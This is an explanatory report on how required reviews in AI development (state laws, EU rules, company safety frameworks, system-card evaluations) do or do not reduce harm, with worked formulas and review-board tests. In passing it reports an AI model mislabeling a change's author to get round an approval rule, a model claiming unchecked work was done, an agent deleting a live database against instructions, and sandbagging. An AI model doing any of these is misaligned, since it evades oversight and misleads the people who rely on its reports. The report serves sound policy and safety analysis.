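# Do required reviews in AI development reduce the risks they are meant to reduce?

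## What review steps exist and who requires them

A review step in AI development is a check that a model, a software change or a product must go through before work on it continues. Somebody examines the item and records what they found, and the item then moves on, goes back for repairs or stops. Software companies have worked this way for decades. Since 2025, legislators in several places have added legal duties for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of these duties require a safety test, while others require a company only to publish a plan or send a form to a state office.

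Reviews in AI development differ in what they examine. In a model review, evaluators give the trained system tasks to find out what it can do, such as help a novice make a weapon or break into a computer network. A product review looks at one use of a model, such as software that ranks job applicants, and at the people it affects. Code review is smaller in scope and far more common. A second engineer reads a colleague's proposed change before it enters the shared codebase. Passing one kind of review is weak evidence of passing another. A model that passed its model review can be used in a hiring tool that treats applicants unfairly, and a one-line code change can switch off a safeguard that the model review relied on.

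Reviews also differ in how much power the reviewer has. In a blocking review, the reviewer can stop or postpone the next stage, while an advisory review produces findings and leaves the decision to someone else. The name on the document rarely shows which kind a company has. What happens when the reviewer objects and the head of the project wants to go ahead anyway is a better test.

Companies set many of these steps themselves in safety frameworks, which are published rules for what tests and safeguards a model needs based on its capabilities. A company can rewrite its own framework, but three US states have passed laws that require large developers to follow the frameworks they write.

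### One model from training to update

While a large American developer is training a large model, any check on the model comes mainly from company policy. Staff test partly trained versions and compare the results with the thresholds in the framework. None of the three state laws requires anyone to examine the model before or during training.

Companies often use a finished model internally, to write code or run experiments, before any customer sees it. Legal requirements begin to matter at this stage. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of the state law known as SB 53, requires the developer's framework to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The company appoints the reviewers, who work largely from test results and the case that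 the safeguards suffice, and it decides whether they can block either step. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

The release stage has the most reviewers. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as already running internal safety evaluations, external red-team tests (outsiders attack the model to find its weaknesses) and limited early access before major launches. Federal testers can now take part if the developer agrees. Outside testers like these normally advise the company's leadership, which makes the release decision.

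California requires the developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a company can release the model and the report at the same time. No one outside the company has to read the report before the model is released.

After release, a "substantially modified" version needs a new transparency report, but developers set out in their own frameworks how they determine whether a modification is substantial. Smaller changes may get only ordinary code review.

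### The rules in December 2026

The table sorts the main rules by what they demand.

| Rule | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | A published plan, binding on the developer, which must cover pre-release review; reports at release, on internal use and after incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | The same kind of plan, in more detail; similar reports; registration |
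| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; plan and audit duties start January 1, 2028 | Similar plan, reports and registration; a yearly outside audit of compliance |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Enforcement began August 2, 2026 | Under the code of practice, a review: model evaluations, normally with outside evaluators; incident reports |
| EU rules for high-risk AI systems | Postponed to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 | A review of the product before it goes on the market |
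| US federal framework | Complete since August 2026 | Nothing compulsory; developers may offer models for testing |

SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, the evaluation group METR's guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), these are developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including cybersecurity, the use of outside assessors and pre-release review. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

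The statute governs the review indirectly, by requiring the developer to describe its approach in a plan and then follow it. It does not specify the test, the passing score or the reviewer. A developer that promises a weak review and carries it out therefore appears to comply.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way out of an evidence dilemma, in which early rules may entrench ineffective policy and late ones may leave the public exposed. The law lets companies design their own practices but requires them to disclose evidence that later legislators can use. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) also defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that outpaces detailed rules. These arguments support making companies publish what they do, but they don't establish that the practices work. An earlier version of the bill also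 included yearly independent audits from 2030, which the legislature dropped (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025).

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of it follows California's law, but the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires somewhat more. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten topics, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. The developer must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each.

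The New York law also covers a narrow set of risks. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Illinois uses the same definition. An unfair hiring tool or a faulty medical device falls outside these laws unless it leads to an incident on that scale.

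The clearest legal barrier in the New York law is a filing requirement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, and filing it involves no examination of the model. Illinois has a similar requirement.

Illinois went furthest in requiring outside review. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law requires registration, incident reporting and release reports from 2027, and the framework and audits from 2028. Each year, a large developer must hire an auditor with demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result.

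Under the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a yearly audit reviews the developer's compliance. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework section, explains material deviations and assesses internal controls. An auditor can find that staff skipped a test they had promised, but the listed duties do not include judging whether the test was any good. Because the audit is yearly, it does not have to come before a launch, and the auditor has no power to block a model's release.

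The developer also has some control over what outsiders learn from the audit. It publishes a summary and a redacted report, and sends the redacted version to the state. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted copy. The law firm reads all three state laws as focusing on transparency and reporting and placing few substantive limits on development, and the texts fit that reading.

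The European Union comes closest to making review of frontier models compulsory. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice describes one way to meet them. According to Kodama and Chen, the Act's safety duties apply from a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

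Signatories must assess their models for help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber ability, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Unlike the state laws, the code also covers the conditions under which evaluators work. They should have enough computing power and staff, adequate documentation and, where the risk calls for it, access to the model's internal workings and to versions with minimal safeguards. The code recommends giving them at least twenty business days of access before release. Independent outside evaluators should help assess each new frontier model unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer". None of the evaluation standards that Kodama and Chen list gives these evaluators a veto.

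These duties became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The reported European delay concerns a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and border control. Under those rules, the provider must complete a product review called a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. In many cases the provider carries out this review itself. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, which Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on July 27. It moved the dates to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems inside other products, according to the industry federation Leaseurope.

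The US federal government has chosen voluntary testing. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners.

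Those 30 days are the maximum length of access, and a company need not wait for the testers to finish, as Tech Times points out, though press accounts sometimes describe them as a waiting period. By its own terms, the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that a White House official had confirmed the framework was complete by its deadline. In this report's terms, the framework is an advisory model review that a developer can decline. Still, its testers handle the model itself, which an Illinois auditor may never do.

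Britain is debating whether the law should require safety reviews of AI models. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers of access to models, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release and a power to stop. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models in a BBC One interview in early December, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports. According to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026), his reason was that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models. He was objecting to one country acting alone, which leaves open whether the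 tests would make anyone safer.

### Compliance and risk

All of these rules have the same gap, which a hypothetical case illustrates. A developer commits in its framework to testing whether a new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Staff run the test on time, and the model gives no useful help. A committee then approves the release, the company publishes the result, and the next auditor confirms that every step took place.

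A developer can do everything it promised without the review making an outbreak less likely. The test might be too easy to reveal an ability the model has, or it might be sound but the company would release the model whatever the result. An older model might also already give the same help to anyone who asks, in which case holding the new one back would protect nobody. The paperwork would be identical in all three cases.

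A law can require a company to carry out a review, and an auditor can confirm that the company did, but even a review carried out exactly as required may not reduce any risk. Finding out whether it made the harm less likely takes a different kind of evidence.

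## Stating the risk and how the review would reduce it

A company can tell whether a review reduces a risk only if somebody has first written down the risk. "We review every product to ensure responsible AI" doesn't name one. A hiring tool could turn away older applicants for years, and the company could still maintain that its review had worked, because nobody had said what the review was supposed to detect.

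### Writing a risk statement

A risk statement names the harm, how it would come about, what the reviewer would see and what would then change. For the hiring tool, an invented one might run as follows:

> The tool may rank applicants over fifty below equally qualified younger ones, so that employers never interview them. The reviewer will submit 2,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age. If the older applicants reach the shortlist less than 95% as often as the younger ones, the company will retrain the tool and test it again before selling it.

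A critic could dispute this statement by arguing that 95% is too lenient or that made-up applications don't resemble real ones. A year later, anyone with access to the records can check whether the reviewer tested the pairs and whether real shortlists show the same pattern.

Incomplete risk statements are harder to spot than empty ones. "Prevent age discrimination" names a harm but no way to detect it. "Measure fairness before launch" includes a test but doesn't specify which score would lead the team to change anything. Asking the team what result would have stopped its most recent launch is a quick way to expose that last gap.

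Research on AI ethics has produced many measures with these gaps. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures from 257 papers and tried to trace each one to a harm, using a chain borrowed from safety engineering. The chain starts with an attribute, an observable property of the system, and a criterion, the limit the attribute should stay within. A hazard occurs when the attribute passes that limit, and the harm is what people then suffer. In lending, for example, the attribute could be how the software distributes approvals, and the criterion could be equal approval rates across groups. The hazard would be unequal rates, and the harm would fall on the people refused loans.

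Rismani and colleagues found little documentation of how the measures relate to harm that users experience, or of what threshold should prompt a change in design or deployment. About 57% of the measures assessed the model and 43% its output, while only a quarter assessed how users and output interact. The papers come from computing research, mostly published between 2017 and 2023, so they show what researchers proposed but provide little evidence of company practice. Still, a reviewer who takes a ready-made fairness score from this literature will often have to decide what score is unacceptable and what should happen when a system receives one.

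### From threat to safeguard

For the gravest harms, developers can't measure risk by waiting for failures and counting them. Safety frameworks therefore use a model's abilities as an early sign of risk. Each framework describes a threat and the ability a model would need for that threat to become real, called the capability threshold. It then specifies tests for that ability and commits the company to safeguards if the model has it.

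Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The protection this provides depends heavily on what counts as "sufficiently". The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its capabilities were far enough from the threshold, or if they had passed it and the required safeguards were in place. A review under such a rule can fail in either case, because the tests may understate what the model can do and the safeguards may be weaker than the company believes.

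Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) shows a whole chain in use. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners without some of those safeguards. One of the threats is that people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. A model crosses Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help them do so.

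The tests included attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and automated tasks such as designing DNA fragments that get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. Anthropic ran these tests on a version without the usual safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. A positive result calls for specific measures: software that blocks dangerous requests in real time, controls on who gets exemptions, rewards for people who report ways around the blocks, and security against theft of the model.

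Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether the model passed CB-1, and treated it as if it had. That is sound when a test is unclear, the safeguards already exist, and the possible harm is enormous.

The next higher threshold, CB-2, was harder to judge. It concerns new kinds of weapons, and a model crosses it if it can substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In one exercise, six teams, each pairing a biologist who had a doctorate with an expert in using language models, worked on protecting crops from an invented plant disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. Graders estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But the model rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered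 new, and it carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them.

Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2 but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It still restricted Fable 5's help with advanced biology. The reviewers had a definite threshold to judge the model against, but they still had to argue about whether the model met it because the evidence didn't settle the question.

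Companies also have to decide which risks get a threshold. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the associated risk is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The first two criteria would improve any risk statement. The other three limit tracking to catastrophes, so they would exclude an unfair hiring tool even though its harm is easy to state and test. OpenAI puts dangers it cannot yet measure well into separate "research categories". The Decoder lists sandbagging among them, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Leaving sandbagging for later is awkward because it could make the tests for other dangers unreliable.

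A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, whereas a framework sets rules in advance for any model. The developer breaks the overall safety claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so that a critic can see which evidence supports which part of the conclusion.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes something close to this for models that a company uses internally. It considers two threats: a model that misbehaves on its own initiative, and an employee who misuses or steals a model. In its scheme, harm requires means, motive and opportunity together. Capability tests give evidence about a model's means. Staged temptations, in which a model could misbehave and seemingly get away with it, give evidence about motive. Permissions and monitoring affect opportunity.

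Since all three have to be present, a developer could in principle argue that a model is safe by ruling out just one. A highly capable model might be acceptable because its permissions leave it nothing to sabotage. The argument then depends entirely on those permissions, so a reviewer should spend the available time looking for flaws in them. Delaney and colleagues also exclude ordinary mistakes, such as faulty code from a model given too hard a task, so a report that followed their template perfectly would contain little about such accidents.

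### How much harm a review prevents

The links between a review and a prevented harm can be written as a formula:

**share of harm prevented = coverage × detection rate × share of findings acted on × share of remedies that work**

Coverage is the share of flawed items that go through the review. The detection rate is the share of flaws in reviewed items that the reviewer finds. The remaining terms are the share of findings that lead to a remedy, such as retraining or a cancelled launch, and the share of remedies that stop the harm.

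Because the terms multiply, the product is zero if any term is zero. The virus test described earlier could fail in three ways, each of which makes a different term zero. If the test is too easy, the detection rate is zero. If the company would release the model whatever the result, nobody acts on the findings. And if an older model already gives the same help to anyone who asks, holding back the new one doesn't work as a remedy.

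Suppose a company launches 200 products in a year and 10 of them have a serious flaw. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Share | Flaws still on track to be prevented | Flaws lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed launches | | 10 | |
| The launch goes through the review | 0.9 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| The reviewer finds the flaw | 0.6 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The company acts on the finding | 0.8 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
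| The remedy works | 0.9 | 3.9 | 0.4 |

The product of the four shares is 0.39, so the review prevents about four of the ten flaws and six reach the public. None of the shares looks alarming alone. A manager who heard that 90% of launches go through review and that teams act on 80% of findings might well assume the company catches most of its problems.

The table also shows where an improvement would help. A perfect detection rate would raise the number of prevented flaws from 3.9 to 6.5, while perfect remedies would raise it only to 4.3. But hiring better reviewers would be a poor use of money for an advisory review whose findings the leadership accepts one time in five. That review prevents about one flaw, and even a reviewer who found every flaw would raise the number only to 1.6.

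The formula treats all ten flaws as equally harmful. If the reviewer tends to find small flaws and miss the worst one, the share of harm prevented is lower than 39%, so it makes sense to calculate severe flaws separately. Catastrophic risks from frontier models have too few cases to fill in the numbers, so for them the formula works as a checklist of what has to go right. Even for common flaws, the detection rate is a guess until someone measures it, for instance by planting flaws for reviewers to find. The formula also leaves out the delay to harmless launches, most of which wait for the same reviewers. Whether preventing four flaws is worth that delay is a separate calculation.

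The calculation also leaves out deterrence. Developers who expect a review may fix a flaw, or drop a bad idea, before any reviewer sees it. If they deal with two of the ten flaws this way, the review prevents 3.1 of the remaining eight, and the total prevented rises to 5.1.

A review can also increase the number of flaws, if developers take less care because somebody else will check. If this raises the number from ten to twelve, the review stops 4.7 and 7.3 reach the public. Without the review, ten would have reached the public, so the net reduction is 2.7. The reviewers' log would look better because it has more findings, even though the review is doing less good. A log with no findings is also ambiguous, since it could come from careful developers or from reviewers who can't detect flaws.

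### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

When a review misses a problem, the usual response is to add another reviewer. If two reviewers each found 60% of flaws and their misses were independent, both would miss a given flaw with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so together they would find 84%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because two engineers with the same training who read the same documents and use the same test will tend to overlook the same things. Suppose that 30% of flaws are invisible to both. If each reviewer still finds 60% of all flaws, each must find 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 86%, of the visible ones. Together they find about 98% of the visible flaws and none of the rest, or about 69% of all flaws. The second reviewer therefore adds 9 percentage points, compared with 24 if the two were independent. In the example of 200 launches, that is about half a flaw a year instead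 of one and a half. A third reviewer of the same kind would add about one more point, and no number of them could find more than 70% of all flaws.

A weaker second reviewer can help more than a stronger one if their blind spots differ from the first reviewer's. For example, a second reviewer who finds only half of the flaws that the first cannot see, and no others, would detect just 15% of all flaws alone, but the pair would detect 75%.

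Tests also have blind spots, and every reviewer who relies on a test shares them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, which are systems that take actions through software tools. The paper compares the catalogue with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agent security that all begin with an attacker. The registry contains 92 safety failures with no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. In one event in the registry, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

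Two teams that both relied on InjecAgent could agree completely that an agent was safe even if neither had looked for that kind of failure. The registry holds only what people chose to disclose, so it can't show how often such failures happen, but it does show that they happen and that InjecAgent doesn't test for them.

Kumar and colleagues had a second reviewer check all 487 records, but that reviewer could see the labels the first had assigned. They declined to report how often the two reviewers agreed because the second reading was not independent. Code review often has the same problem because the second approver sees the first one's approval before opening the change.

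### A test the model has outgrown

A link can also break after years of working. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress. Anthropic used to check for this with automated research tasks, such as making code run faster.

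A model that failed these tasks surely could not do the work of a research team, so failure ruled out the danger. Passing them was much weaker evidence that a model could do that work, because a model can excel at a well-defined exercise and still be very bad at deciding what to study next.

Mythos 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but one of the tasks. The exception was writing a compiler, where it passed 85% of the complex tests, short of the 90% threshold. On another task, it made a program run 431 times faster, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold gain with 40 hours of human effort. Anthropic concluded that the suite "no longer provides evidence" that the model falls short of the risk threshold. A model just under the risk threshold would now get much the same results as one well over it.

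Staff could have kept running the tasks and filing the scores, and an auditor who checked only that the tests took place would have found nothing wrong. Instead, Anthropic disclosed that the tests had stopped working, and its decision no longer relies on them. It also disclosed that one task had run on whatever processors were available. On fixed hardware, the score of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, rose from 42 to 61. The error did not change the outcome, because both scores were far above the mark of 4, but it had gone unnoticed through several published results.

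The judgment now rests mainly on experience. Anthropic's employees used Mythos 5 extensively in their own work and did not find it close to replacing them, least of all the senior ones. To support this judgment, the company used Claude to search 886 everyday uses for problems. In 41 of them the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. These are real shortcomings in the kind of work the threshold is about, but we can't tell from them how rare such mistakes would have to become before Anthropic changed its mind.

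Anthropic also looks at speed, and sees no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. Stating the risk as a doubling is better, because a doubling either happens or doesn't. But Anthropic doesn't publish most of its internal measures of research speed, for competitive reasons, so outsiders mostly can't check its claim.

METR, the outside evaluator, ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that the model probably cannot fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and said a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information. METR's conclusion agrees with Anthropic's but has some of the same weakness, because it also relies on the general trend and on what Anthropic chose to tell METR.

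A replacement test would have to allow a result unfavourable to the company. For example, senior researchers could grade month-long projects without knowing whether a colleague or the model had done the work. If the model's projects scored as well as the colleagues' in half of the comparisons, the company would treat the threshold as crossed. The test would be slow and expensive, and researchers might recognise the model's style, but everyone would know beforehand which result meant the threshold had been crossed.

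### The sign-off rule Amazon says does not exist

A dispute at Amazon shows how a review can miss the cause of the problem that prompted it. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, recounts that the company's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. The newspaper also reported a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated this as fact.

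Amazon told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that it does not require such sign-offs. In its public reply, Amazon stated that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", although its own account includes the tool's inaccurate advice. It blamed systems that had let one engineer's error spread further than it should have.

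Some of the reporting supports the opposite view. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document for the meeting about the outages. It reported that the first version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone deleted the phrase before the meeting. Roytburg also cites a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right about the rule.

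If Amazon is right about the causes, none of the incidents involved AI-written code, so having a senior engineer check such code would not have prevented them. If "AI-assisted" also covers changes based on an AI tool's advice, the rule might have prevented one incident, but only if the senior engineer knew the wiki page was out of date.

The press reported losses from two outages, with 120,000 orders lost on March 2 and 6.3 million on March 5. According to NDTV, which draws on internal documents reported by Business Insider, the March 5 outage came from a change that somebody deployed without going through the formal documentation and approval process. The review process didn't cover that change, and adding another approval wouldn't stop people from skipping approval unless the software blocked any deployment that lacked it.

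The same documents describe another measure that fits the harm better. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary tightening for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, with extra approvals, more documentation and automated reliability checks. It selects changes by the damage they could do, regardless of who or what wrote the code. Amazon's public denial concerns new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, so it does not contradict the report of this reset.

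In an earlier case at Amazon's cloud business, the review matched the cause more closely. Amazon blamed a disruption in December 2025 on misconfigured access controls, and then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. It could explain in one sentence that someone might get more access than they should have, and that a colleague would look at the request before it took effect.

Rules that apply only to AI-assisted work have another weakness, because they depend on honest labels. At Anthropic, one proposed change needed two approvals because an AI agent had written it. Mythos 5, asked to help get the change approved, followed a note in its memory files and tried to record the human user as the author, which would have reduced the requirement to one approval. Anthropic reports in the system card that an automatic permission check blocked the attempt, without anyone having to notice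 the false label.

### Reviews without a specific risk

Some people object that this asks too much, because a company that reviews only for harms it can already describe will miss the ones nobody has thought of. This is a good objection, particularly for AI, where new models can do things their developers did not plan. OpenAI accepted it early, and its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* committed the company to keep searching for "currently unknown categories of catastrophic risk".

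Open-ended searches do find problems. Anthropic found the false-author episode by looking through ordinary use for anything a competent employee wouldn't do, without a specific test for it. But this is also the easiest kind of review to defend indefinitely, because reviewers can always take an empty result to mean there was nothing to find.

The people running such a search can still say what it should produce. They might commit to 500 hours of free exploration on each new model and predict that, over a year, it will reveal at least three problems that no existing test covers and that lead to a new test or safeguard. These numbers are invented, and sensible ones would depend on the model. The company can also compare its findings with incidents after release. If users keep running into kinds of failure that the explorers never reported, the search isn't working, and more hours of it are unlikely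 to help.

Another defence is that reviews produce evidence for later rules, even if they prevent little harm now. This is again the "evidence dilemma" argument for California's SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues add that government bodies should check what companies disclose about the risks and about how well their safety practices work.

The argument is strong when policymakers know little and a wrong rule would be hard to undo. It is weaker on whether reports will affect decisions. Evidence is useful only if it could change a decision, and reports can accumulate for years without doing so. They may also be impossible to compare if companies use different tests or keep the most informative figures private, as Anthropic does with its research speed. Delaney and colleagues offer their common template partly to allow comparison between companies. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California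 needs a stronger system of evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

People can tell whether an evidence-gathering review has failed if its sponsors name in advance the decision it is meant to inform. A legislature might say that it will decide by 2029 whether to require outside testing before release, and that it first needs to know how often outside testers found serious problems that the company's own staff had missed. If the reports don't show this by the deadline, the review has failed at its stated purpose, however much the companies have filed. Until then, its defenders should describe it as a way of learning, and they can't also count it as protection unless they have a separate risk statement for that.

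A review may also be justified even if it doesn't reduce harm. People whose job applications or benefits depend on a system may have a right to be heard before others impose it on them, just as a defendant has a right to speak even when the verdict looks certain. The number of flaws such a review finds is therefore not enough to judge it by. It may still find flaws, because rejected applicants know things about a hiring tool that its developers don't, and the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected were often disconnected from where people experience harm.

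Consultation can also fail, often in ways that are easy to check. The affected people may never have heard about the review, or it may have opened after the company signed the contract. In a usable commitment, the company would promise to show the plan to a named group at least sixty days before the decision, answer each objection in writing, and publish what it changed. Not every consultation has to change the outcome, but if the company has held twenty and cannot point to one objection that altered anything, the participants have good reason to doubt that they had a say.

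## Testing whether reviewers catch planted problems

Nobody knows the detection rate in ordinary reviews, because a missed flaw leaves no record until it does harm. A company can measure the rate by giving reviewers problems it already knows about and counting how many they find, then use the result in the prevention formula instead of a guess.

### Designing the test

The planted problems should be examples of the risk described in the risk statement. For the hiring tool that may pass over applicants older than fifty, a tester could prepare copies that shortlist older applicants 90%, 80% or 60% as often as equally qualified younger ones. A copy that crashes at launch would not test whether reviewers can detect age discrimination. Some of the faults should be subtle, because a test with only obvious ones will overstate how well reviewers find problems.

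Reviewers may know the company runs such tests, but they shouldn't know which items are planted, or they will probably read those more carefully. Someone outside the review team has to keep the list and make sure a planted fault can't reach customers if the reviewers miss it.

The test also needs clean items to measure how often reviewers stop harmless work, since a reviewer who stops everything has a perfect detection rate. Suppose reviewers receive 20 faulty and 20 clean items, and stop 15 of the faulty ones and 4 of the clean ones (invented numbers). Their detection rate is 75% and their false hold rate is 20%. If only 10 of the year's 200 real launches have a serious flaw, reviewers with these rates will stop 7 or 8 flawed launches and 38 harmless ones, so about five in six holds will be false.

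Before the test starts, the tester should write down what counts as finding a fault. A reviewer might reject the biased hiring tool only because its manual is out of date. The developer will then update the manual and resubmit the tool with the bias still in it, so the score sheet should record the decision and the reason separately.

The company has to repeat the test whenever the staff, the review method or the products change much, and should run it while reviewers have their normal workload.

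### A fake study sent to ethics boards

Institutional review boards are committees, with decades of history, that must approve most research on people in the United States before it begins. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes, tested them with a made-up study. Kutz (2009) described the test to Congress on the GAO's behalf in *Human Subjects Research*.

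The investigators invented a company, a researcher with a forged CV and medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several examples of "significant risk" devices in Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance. The investigators sent the plan for a human trial to three independent boards. They chose these boards because their initial paperwork looked less burdensome than other boards' paperwork.

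One board voted seven to zero to approve the trial. It had asked for minor edits, mainly a consent form that a fifth-grader could read, and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device, so the board skipped the risk assessment. A search of the FDA's public database would have shown no such clearance. The board also never saw the results of the earlier animal tests mentioned in the plan.

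The other two boards rejected the study. One asked for the animal results, and an employee there later called the plan "junk". A member of the other board called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

Two of the three boards caught the unsafe device, but none questioned the forged CV or licence. A single overall detection score would have hidden that difference.

The investigators also set up a fake review board that used a mailbox as its office and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve adding a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed the fake board in its directory and approved the fake device company's application for the status it needed to seek federal research money. Three employees handled about 300 board registrations and 300 such applications a month, and they checked that the forms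 were complete but not that the contents were true.

The investigators picked the three boards for their light paperwork, so the results can't be used to estimate how many boards nationwide would have approved the study. But a careless or dishonest company might pick similar boards. If one board in three would approve a bad study, and a company can apply to three, it has about a 70% chance of at least one approval. The same concern applies to any review where the developer chooses the reviewer, including the yearly audits in Illinois. The investigators sent no sound study for comparison, so the test didn't measure how often the two stricter boards delay good research.

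ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the approving board as Coast IRB of Colorado. Coast, which later closed, responded that it had thought its members' professional credentials protected its system well.

Fourteen years after the covert test, GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that the government still did not know how well the boards protect people. Of about 2,300 boards, the FDA inspected an average of 133 a year, and the HHS office that also oversees them inspected about seven. These inspections check whether boards follow the regulations, and neither agency had examined whether the reviews prevent harm.

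According to GAO, it is hard to measure how much a review board contributes to protection, because researchers have no validated measure of protection and a board is only one safeguard among several. Officials also pointed to a lack of money for such research. Experts had suggested sending boards mock study plans to see whether they spot the main ethical problems, but few researchers had tried it. The department's inspector general had already called for work on performance measures in 1998.

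HHS agreed to explore the options and held meetings on them in 2023 and 2024. GAO now lists that recommendation as "Closed – Implemented", although the department did not adopt a new way to measure effectiveness.

### Errors planted in journal manuscripts

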